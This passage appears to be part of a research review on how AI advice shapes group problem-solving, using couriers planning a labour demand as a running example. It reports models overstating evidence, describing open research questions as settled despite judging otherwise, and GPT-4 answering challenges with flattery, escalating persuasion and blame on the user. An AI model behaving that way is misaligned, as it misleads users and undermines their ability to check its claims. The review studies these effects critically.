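Besides sorting complaints, a group can define a problem by *reframing* it, which means changing their view of what the problem is. In a standard example, office workers complain that the elevators are slow, but running them faster would be unsafe. If the problem is that waiting is frustrating, the owner can improve the waiting area instead. Similarly, the couriers might treat unpaid waiting as a problem with pay or with restaurants starting to cook too late.

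Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, tested whether GPT-4o helps people reframe problems. They gave each of 280 people with design experience one of three problems, such as colleagues who can no longer agree on where to have lunch. Of the participants, 62 worked without AI, 72 received ready-made frames from GPT-4o, 88 used it in a structured nine-step process, and 58 chatted with it freely. Fifteen people with a strong understanding of reframing then rated the resulting frames for novelty and usefulness, without knowing which method had produced them.

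Neither novelty nor usefulness differed significantly between the four approaches. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The researchers also excluded 176 of their 456 recruits, including people who were supposed to use an LLM and didn't, so the groups were somewhat less comparable than random assignment would have made them.

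The people who used GPT-4o thought it had helped, giving its support for creative work average ratings between 61 and 65 out of 100, a range the scale's developers consider good. But 93 of the 218 reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not novel, repeated one another or didn't solve the problem. One participant wrote that the model could not understand why the shared lunch mattered to the staff.

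Shin and colleagues conclude that LLMs widen the gap between experts and novices. Among people who used GPT-4o, experts' frames were 12.5% more novel than novices', while there was no significant gap among those who worked alone. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the main result. Only 18 experts worked alone, so the study could easily have missed a similar gap in that group, and finding a significant gap in one group but not the other does not show that the gaps differ in size.

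This result conflicts with GigSense's less than it appears to, because the tasks differed. GigSense users had to digest many complaints, which takes a long time by hand. The designers' problem fit in one paragraph, so an LLM could not save them much reading. Participants in both studies worked individually, and any bad suggestions came from the model itself.

### Summaries that claim more than their sources

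Researchers have measured overly broad output most carefully in summaries of scientific papers. For example, one clinical trial tested the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at one of two doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

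Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category of people without stating a quantity, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When asked simply for a summary, Llama 3.3 produced 89 summaries that contained one, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40.

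In a separate test on full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in LLM summaries as in summaries by medical experts. If a fifth of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, odds five times as high would mean that just over half of the LLM summaries did. However, changing "lowered" to "lowers" was enough for a conclusion to count as broad, although that alone would mislead few readers, and the researchers did not check whether the broader claims were true.

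When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that LLMs rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, which may be one reason the models tend to draw broad conclusions.

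The models in that test are now out of date, but newer systems have the same problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven newer systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one LLM searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third step scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence as a whole. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions materially overstated the evidence, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

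These percentages depend on an LLM's judgment and may be too high. In a check of 73 conclusions, a human agreed with only 62% of the material overstatements the LLM flagged. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

Some conclusions joined separate findings into a claim that no document had tested. Others dropped the conditions under which a result held, or called a question settled when it wasn't. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising seemed especially likely to produce overstatements, because the model had to justify a choice. The couriers would be asking this kind of question if they asked which demand to make.

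One cause was that the systems had barely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and for the rest they relied mostly on short extracts from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tried giving the models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both:

| Condition | Luna: conclusions overstated | Sonnet 5: conclusions overstated |
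|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Careful instructions can thus help, although the 2025 result might suggest otherwise. They help most when users give the model the text. A group can do this by uploading its documents instead of asking the model to find them.

Sometimes a model overstates the evidence even though it can recognize the error. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, and the models could search only for earlier work, so the right answer was always no. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it was right 98% of the time. When it answered normally, it said plainly in only 8% of its answers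 that the question was open. In the rest, it tended to describe earlier work as having mostly answered the question.

The systems tested produced 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered one of these questions, and 34 were wrong. When Zyskind asked the same models to check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. More capable models gave more accurate yes-or-no judgments, but they also showed a larger gap between those judgments and their ordinary answers. A more capable model may therefore assess evidence better without describing it more clearly.

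If the couriers asked whether anyone had tried to win paid waiting time, a vague answer like this could persuade them that the idea was old. Zyskind did not test that on people. Other AI models, acting as readers, almost never advised dropping a project after a vague answer, though they often advised explaining what was new about it. Building the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling models to state their judgment first helped much less, because they still went on to describe the earlier work in the same way.

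*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, cites studies in which people preferred LLM summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in the LLM summaries. Both sets of findings can be true, since a summary that invents nothing can still leave out the conditions that limit a result.

### Whose comments the summary leaves out

Summaries of public comments are closer to the couriers' problem than summaries of medical trials are. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions from people in the United States and had 18 models summarize them. Thousands of other people rated a sample of the summaries, and the researchers used these ratings to train a small model to score the rest.

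They then collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two topics and asked respondents whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, the summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The summaries represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

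The bias is consistent but small. The scores are also rough, since the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. The study compared LLMs with one another, not with human note-takers, who may neglect unusual views just as much. Any short summary has to give rare opinions less space than common ones, but a rare comment sometimes contains the fact that would change the decision, as in a hidden profile task.

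Summary scores rose as the models received more comments, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The couriers therefore have reason to be cautious about giving a model 1,000 complaints at once, though the study did not test whether working in batches would help.

A summary of a discussion can also mention every position but lose the reasoning that connects them. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes testing for this by mapping the arguments around each proposal in a debate and comparing them with the arguments that remain in the summary. It applies the test to European Parliament debates as a proof of concept, so the results don't provide a general error rate.

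### Better ideas, but more alike

There is good evidence that LLMs can help people propose solutions. Shin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from an LLM. The ideas made less creative writers' stories 6.3% more novel and 10.7% more useful, but more creative writers gained little.

In the same experiment, the stories written with AI were more similar to one another, even though each writer could be better off. Five couriers who each consulted an LLM might likewise bring better proposals than they would have written alone, but fewer different ones. They need only one demand, so this matters little if the shared proposal is good, but if it is wrong or too vague, they may have no alternative to consider.

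*Fixation*, in which a person gets stuck on an example and stops looking for alternatives, is different from similarity between people. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people sketched designs with the image generator Midjourney, with Google's image search, or with no aid. The Midjourney group's designs were less varied and less original, and often copied details from the generated pictures. *FocusGen* (2026) adds that image generators led to fewer ideas. The experiment involved pictures, which may be easier to copy than written suggestions.

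Asking several models for ideas does not seem to solve the problem of similarity. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made LLMs' ideas more novel, but that different models still produced very similar ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends asking the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding, although some personas work better than others.

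How people use an LLM may affect how varied their ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with an LLM that asked them questions had more diverse ideas than people who received ideas from it in one go. LLM suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one creativity task but not when people were inventing products. A group that wants variety could therefore ask the model for questions first and answers later. There may be a trade-off, because people with less guidance also had less help improving their ideas. AI advice can also still mislead whoever screens the proposals afterwards.

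### Suggestions at the wrong moment

If the model posts a finished proposal while the couriers are still listing possibilities, they may start judging it and stop adding their own ideas. For this reason, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recommends that in the first stage an AI should check facts on request and hint at areas to explore, not offer concrete solutions. The paper also discusses *production blocking*, in which people lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak. A model that posts long messages could presumably lengthen the wait.

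*ProACT* (2026) sets out a rule for when a model in a group conversation should post without being asked. At each turn, the model should post only if the conversation shows that the group's work is breaking down, the message addresses that particular breakdown, and the group is likely to benefit. It should stay silent if members are making progress or already sorting out the difficulty themselves. The accurate recap that interrupted two couriers as they were about to settle a disagreement would break this rule. Following the rule in that case would be hard, because the model would have to recognize from the text that they were about to settle it.

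Two studies of programmers give some idea of how interruptions affect people, though writing code is not the same as brainstorming. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), individual programmers needed less time to interpret help that an AI offered unprompted than help they requested, perhaps because it suited what they were doing. But some said the automatic responses broke their flow of thought and confused them, most often when they used a version that gave no visible sign of the AI's presence.

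*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) studied pairs of programmers working with AI. The pairs found a shared AI less disruptive than separate personal AIs, which split their attention. They were much more likely to use suggestions they had requested than unrequested ones, many of which they ignored as irrelevant. Some welcomed an unrequested suggestion when it was timely and offered a new perspective. People who worked alone with the AI relied on it heavily and used both kinds of suggestion more readily than the pairs did.

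## Experiments on individuals given wrong advice

To study how people respond to bad suggestions, researchers have given them advice that was wrong, or often wrong, and recorded their answers. Participants work alone, like a courier who consults a chatbot at home before a meeting.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six similar questions, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Everyone could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some people also had access to answers from an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash.

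The researchers asked about minor visual details from films, which online text would rarely mention, so that the model would probably make something up. It was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment people queried the model live, and in the other four they saw one of three answers it had given earlier. For the ship, these were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, while the right answer was a sea monster or a griffin. Of the 18 recorded answers, only two overlap with answers the researchers accepted (a green turtle, and a white football uniform with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored at most about 11% on average.

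In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. The last three experiments also measured accuracy. Among people with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence. Among people with no money at stake, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the fourth experiment, in which they got a reminder of this rule at every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the sum of the other two columns.

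| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake, no AI | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| No money at stake, AI available | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| Money at stake, no AI | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| Money at stake, AI available | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

With AI available, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached without it. Under the payment rule, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

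Financial incentives made people more willing to admit ignorance, raising the share of questions they declined to answer by nine percentage points without AI and six with it. These increases were similar, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller one when AI was available. The incentives also made people consult the AI less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

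In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unrequested beside every question. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI, so the effect doesn't depend on people asking the AI for help. A model that posts unrequested facts in the couriers' group chat could have the same effect. If nobody knows what the company pays in the next city, one of them will probably call a courier there to find out, but once the model has supplied a figure, calling seems unnecessary.

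### Wrong answers that already seem right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test. People can solve its puzzles by reasoning alone, but each has a wrong answer that tends to come to mind first. For example, a courier's bag and lock cost €110 together, and the bag costs €100 more than the lock. Many people first think the lock costs €10, but it costs €5.

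In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory each worked on seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the right answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

When people opened the chat, they followed wrong answers 79.8% of the time and right answers 92.7% of the time, so they showed some judgment. They opened it for only about half the puzzles, so across all puzzles with a planted error, they followed the wrong advice about 42% of the time.

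Even 80% is a poor measure of the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. Without AI, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before showing them the advice.

The accuracy figures give a better idea of how many people changed their minds. People without AI were right 45.8% of the time, and people with access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers were right 31.5% of the time. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, this 14.3-point drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it. It would then have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations. That is still a lot of harm, but about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

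Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, where people use the AI as a tool but keep thinking. They classified people who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, and people who rejected it and got the puzzle right as having offloaded. This distinction is rough, because a person could check the chatbot's arithmetic carefully, make the same mistake and still be counted as having surrendered.

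People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong advice.

In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for everyone else, and followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice.

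Wrong advice still did harm when people received payment and feedback. They were right on 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Participants got both payment and feedback or neither, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Feedback may matter more, and groups rarely get it so quickly. The couriers might wait months to find out whether they had made the right demand, and they would never learn what another demand would have achieved.

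### What a written explanation adds

The answers in both sets of experiments usually came with supporting detail, so the results don't show whether people were responding to the answer or to the detail. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 innovation proposals should advance in a competition. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

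The proposals were real entries in a 2024 competition on health equity, and GPT-4 wrote the recommendations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and the other 156 as non-expert community screeners. GPT-4 made some errors on its own, so the researchers did not need to plant any.

Health proposals have no answer key, so the researchers used the verdicts of four human experts to decide which recommendations were errors, as Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* explains. A decision counted as correct if it matched the experts' verdict, regardless of what later happened to the proposal. The experts may have been wrong about some proposals, especially unusual ones, so the AI's "errors" include any cases where it was right and they were wrong.

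People who saw only the recommendation agreed with the experts more often than people who worked without AI. According to Lane and colleagues' 2025 abstract, people who also saw a rationale did better than those without AI, but no better than those who saw the recommendation alone. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the 2026 version as finding that recommendations improved decisions when given alone and not when given with explanations.

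Both versions found that the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, chiefly when it recommended rejection. Okoone puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75% in both AI conditions and 54% among people who never saw its recommendations. The overall rate therefore does not show most of the rationales' effect, which was to lead evaluators to reject more of the weak proposals but also substantially more of the ones the experts wanted to keep. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that the rationales were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

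A mistaken rejection is hard to discover later. If the couriers adopt a bad demand, the company's response may show them what was wrong with it. But suppose a model advises them to drop paid waiting time from their demands because restaurants, not the company, decide how long an order takes. The advice sounds sensible, and if they follow it, they will see no later evidence that they should have kept the demand.

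Other experiments found that bad explanations can be convincing. In a test with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deliberately deceptive AI-generated explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. DHInsights describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Explanations written by an LLM influenced people without medical training even when the explanations were wrong.

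The evidence is mixed. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. People liked having the explanations, but eye tracking showed that they spent time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. This could lead them to miss an error in the plan.

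SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another unsettled case, a paper by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropping the phrase and reporting that differences in catching errors across the four conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

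Explanations probably help when they give the reader something to check. If the model classifies waiting as a minor complaint and lists the ID numbers of the complaints it counted, a courier can read a few of them. A paragraph on why waiting matters less than pay gives the courier nothing similar to check, even if it is well written.

### When people challenge the answer

A careful person relaying a model's advice to a group might first ask the model whether it is sure. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4 in a similar way. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that the researchers examined 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

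The replies escalated in three stages. When the consultant first questioned its recommendation, the model added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant pressed further, the model apologized, flattered and promised to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Under still more questioning, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. In one reply it shifted the blame to the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

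The consultants appear to have taken part in an earlier experiment with 758 of BCG's staff. According to BCG, the business problem in that experiment had a right answer, and the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. The researchers chose a task on which the model was likely to make errors, rather than planting errors themselves.

The study is good evidence about GPT-4's replies but weaker evidence about the people reading them. Walsh does not say how many consultants gave in. He also reports no comparison with cases where the model's first answer was right and defending it was appropriate. Downes doubts that the task has one correct answer, and if two brands were defensible, some of this "persuasion" was ordinary argument. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023. Walsh gives the number of consultants as 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs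 Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to check the model's answers.

Still, asking a chatbot to justify itself is a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that made the mistake, in the same conversation. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which fits Zyskind's finding that separate checks exposed most of the models' wrong claims. A courier who only argues with the chatbot could do harm by bringing the meeting a wrong answer and several new arguments for it.

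### Why people accept wrong advice

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgments towards it. It could explain why the automatic answers about films had so much influence, since people saw them before settling on their own. None of these four studies tested this directly by comparing people who saw the advice first with people who answered first. Anchoring may also be too weak to explain the effect by itself. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. People choosing between a griffin and a wolf could not move partway, so they had to keep their own answer or take the model's.

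The models' fluency probably contributed. One recorded answer wrongly states that a character named Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when she drives a Toyota, and adds that the car is a notable part of her "practical and resourceful nature". When a person gives that kind of detail, it is a fairly good sign of knowledge, because someone who remembers what a car suggests about its driver will usually remember the car. An LLM can produce the detail just as easily when it has the car wrong. The best evidence here for this explanation is the effect of the written rationales on rejections, because evaluators in both AI conditions saw the same recommendations.

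Marcoccia and colleagues could not separate several possible causes of the drop in "I don't know" answers. People may trust the AI, they may feel it is easier to commit when an answer is available, or a fluent reply may suppress their doubts. Participants might also have assumed that researchers would not supply a useless tool. Whatever the cause, small payments made people decline to answer more often and get more answers right, so at least some of those who copied the model could have done otherwise.

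People also differ in how readily they follow wrong AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, trust still predicted who followed the AI, but the intelligence score did not. If the courier who trusts AI most volunteers to run the complaints through the model, the group gets its summary from the person least likely to question it.

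These explanations call for different remedies. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice should reduce anchoring, but it would do little for someone who has no answer to write down. It also would not stop a model from generating arguments for its advice afterwards.

### Everyday errors are rarer, and colleagues can object

The AI was wrong on nearly every film question and about half the puzzles, far more often than a current model would be in most ordinary work. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others. The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore measures the effect of wrong advice on people rather than the effect of giving them AI.

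Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate of that effect, because people there were right 71.0% of the time when the chatbot was right. If it is right with probability *a*, a person with access to it will be right with probability

0.710*a* + 0.315(1 − *a*)

When *a* is above about 36%, this is more than the 45.8% that people managed alone. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 67%. So an individual can gain from a fairly unreliable adviser, even while accepting most of its errors. The estimate assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, but they might well consult it more and check it less.

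That last possibility means planted errors could also understate one part of the problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research on the cost of keeping people vigilant. When an AI is almost always right, nearly all the effort spent checking it is wasted, and an organization has to pay people more to keep them careful. A better model would then make fewer mistakes, but people would be more likely to miss each one. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

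Most participants also knew little that could help them with the tasks. Few people have reason to remember a turtle in an Italian cartoon, whereas the couriers know their own working conditions well.

Finally, participants had no one to compare answers with. Suppose three people had each consulted the recorded answers about the pirate ship and then met. Each would have seen a boar, a crocodile or a wolf at random, so eight times out of nine at least two of them would have seen different animals, which would have given the group a reason to doubt the model. Whether people in groups act on such doubts is a separate question. If they had looked at one answer on a shared screen, all three would have seen the same animal and would not have had this reason for doubt.

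## Experiments on groups working with a wrong or unhelpful AI

An AI's advice may change what a group discusses even if members doubt the advice and later reject it. An experiment that planted bad advice in live meetings found this effect even though most participants did not see the AI as part of their team.

### Misleading clues in a live meeting

Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024), in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, had 69 people work on a puzzle by video call, in 20 teams of three or four. The puzzle shows treasure chests, some of them cursed, and the team has to work out the hidden rule behind each curse. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems do not touch. The team then combines the rules into a final answer. Teams had 40 minutes, and the puzzle is hard enough that most do not finish.

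An "AI Puzzle Master", which appeared as a black screen with a voice, interrupted the teams every five to seven minutes with a clue. The experimenters had recorded all the clues beforehand, so it was not an LLM and could not answer questions. Ten teams heard helpful clues, for example that the octopus curse had to do with the separation between the gems. The other ten heard irrelevant or false clues, for example that the curse had to do with the gems' sizes. In each set of ten, five teams heard a professional actor and five heard a robotic text-to-speech voice.

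After each clue, teams talked more about whatever it had mentioned, even when the clue was unhelpful. Overall, they were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object the assistant had mentioned as one it had not. The researchers compared objects within the same stretch of conversation, so the result does not simply reflect teams moving on to new topics over time.

In the first 15 minutes, Team 18, three people who heard unhelpful clues in a human voice, mentioned the gems seven times and called them "diamonds" each time. Then the assistant gave a useless clue about a different curse, the "computer hex", and used the word "gems". The team turned to the computer hex, which they had not discussed before, and could not find the pattern in the clue. Over the next five minutes they mentioned the gems eight times and said "gem" every time.

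The next clue, about the gems' sizes, contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see. One member suggested that the clues might be meant to mislead them. Another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." Ten minutes later somebody raised the same doubt, and the team ran out of time without solving the puzzle.

One member had found the problem halfway through the session and said so, but the team never settled the question. The assistant's title of puzzle master may have contributed, since a puzzle master normally knows the answer. Zvelebilova and colleagues accept that some participants may have taken the title as a sign of authority. In the survey afterwards, people who had heard unhelpful clues rated the assistant much less trustworthy than those who had heard helpful ones. Across all conditions, 77% said it was not part of their team.

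Even a clue that nobody believes takes time to discuss and reject. The paper does not compare how much of the puzzle teams solved with helpful clues and with unhelpful ones, so it is unknown how much this hurt their performance.

### Borrowed words

The researchers also recorded whether teams adopted the assistant's names for things, such as "duel" for a symbol that people might otherwise call "swords". The table, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, shows how much more often teams used the assistant's names for the curses after it had spoken.

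| Assistant | Change in share of mentions using its word |
|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | +15 points |
| Human voice, unhelpful | about +11 points |
| Robotic voice, helpful | about +6 points |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | about −1 point |

Zvelebilova and colleagues conclude that teams with unhelpful clues resisted the assistant's words for the curses, which were central to the task. Going by these estimates, they did so only when its voice was robotic. With a human voice, teams picked up the unhelpful assistant's words almost as often as the helpful one's, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

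They also report that teams with unhelpful clues adopted the assistant's words for less important objects. The researchers suggest that people guard against a poor adviser on the main question but still pick up its wording on other matters. This is plausible, and Team 18 did this, but the statistical evidence is thin. The researchers tracked only two such objects, gems and symbols, and the assistant never mentioned symbols, so the result depends on whether people said "gem". Use of that word rose by about 11 points in teams with unhelpful clues and fell by 16 points in teams with helpful ones. The paper's large effect, 27 points, is the difference between these two changes. There is no obvious reason why helpful clues would make people use the word "gem" less, so part of the difference may be chance.

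A team could also trust the assistant without adopting its words. Team 19 trusted its helpful assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse the assistant called "quadruple bypass".

Saying "gem" instead of "diamond" is harmless, but a borrowed word could do damage if it carried a wrong classification. For example, if a model labels the complaints about waiting "restaurant problems" and the five couriers start using the phrase, they have partly accepted that the company is not responsible. The experiment did not test this, because the puzzle contained no such loaded words.

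A later version of the paper adds an experiment on whether people keep using an AI's words after they stop using the AI. In it, 97 people each used ChatGPT-4o to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot's language either warm or formal, so that "sorry" was common in one version and "regarding" in the other. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which version they had used asked how a customer service team should handle complaints. On average, each remark contained 3.00 words that the person had seen from the chatbot, compared with 2.79 words that someone with the other version had seen. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one extra word in every five remarks.

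Some of this may be ordinary learning. Someone who has just written five sympathetic replies might recommend sympathy, and would need words like "sorry" to do so. A separate comparison of what people wrote about team strategy before and after using the chatbot found no significant difference between the versions. Neither version gave wrong advice, so this experiment tests how far the chatbot's language spreads rather than its errors. It suggests that a courier who uses a private assistant at home could bring some of its wording to the meeting without mentioning it.

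### A human voice and a robotic one

After the puzzle in the team experiment, participants rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how closely teammates' answers agreed. Surprisingly, they agreed least in teams that heard unhelpful clues in a human voice and most in teams that heard unhelpful clues in a robotic voice. Teams given unhelpful clues in the human voice also rarely said "we", while the pronouns used by teams given them in the robotic voice suggested strong cohesion.

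Zvelebilova and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can treat the assistant as an outsider. A team can unite against an assistant that talks nonsense in a robotic voice, but members are less sure whether to exclude one that sounds human. If so, making a chatbot sound more like a colleague could make its mistakes more disruptive.

The data do not fully support this explanation. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether a bad robotic assistant brings people closer together than having no assistant. With five teams per condition, one unusually friendly or quarrelsome team could change the results, and the pronoun counts are totals for all five. The paper also misreports the survey statistics, giving F(3,65) = 5.5 with a p-value of 0.041, when an F of that size would give a p-value of about 0.002. The test treats 69 people as separate observations, although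 agreement is a property of each team and there were only 20 teams.

Group members can also agree without understanding the problem. Five couriers who all believe that low fees are the main complaint would score as perfectly aligned even if they were wrong.

### Teams that answered first

Team 18 failed to resolve its doubts about the assistant, but some groups handle wrong advice well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with LLM-based agents. Each team had up to three people and picked two agents from a pool of 16. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. No one scripted the agents' mistakes, although the question writers deliberately looked for questions that were hard for both people and AI.

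In one part of the game, the players first discussed a question and agreed on an answer without AI. They then saw each agent's answer, with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change their own answer. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other agent answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer.

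Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time, and missed a correct suggestion when their own answer was wrong 3.9% of the time. The paper is unclear about what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all 1,440 decisions, the first happened about 24 times and the second about 56 times. Teams with AI did better overall than either the players or the agents alone.

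A wrong agent seems to have caused more trouble by agreeing with the team than by contradicting it. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other agent suggested the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams had some reason to keep their answer, since two of the three sources supported it, and when people and AI disagreed, the confidence scores were hardly better than chance at showing who was right. The 1.7% figure leaves these cases out because the team had no right answer to give up, so it understates the harm that wrong suggestions did.

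This could easily happen to the couriers. If they already think low fees are the main problem, they will not feel misled by a model that makes the same mistake, and they may dismiss the one colleague who has counted the complaints about waiting. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were especially prone to this, because they were overconfident in their first answers.

Wrong suggestions sometimes did no harm or may even have helped. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the agents started with the right answer, the team found it during the final discussion. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

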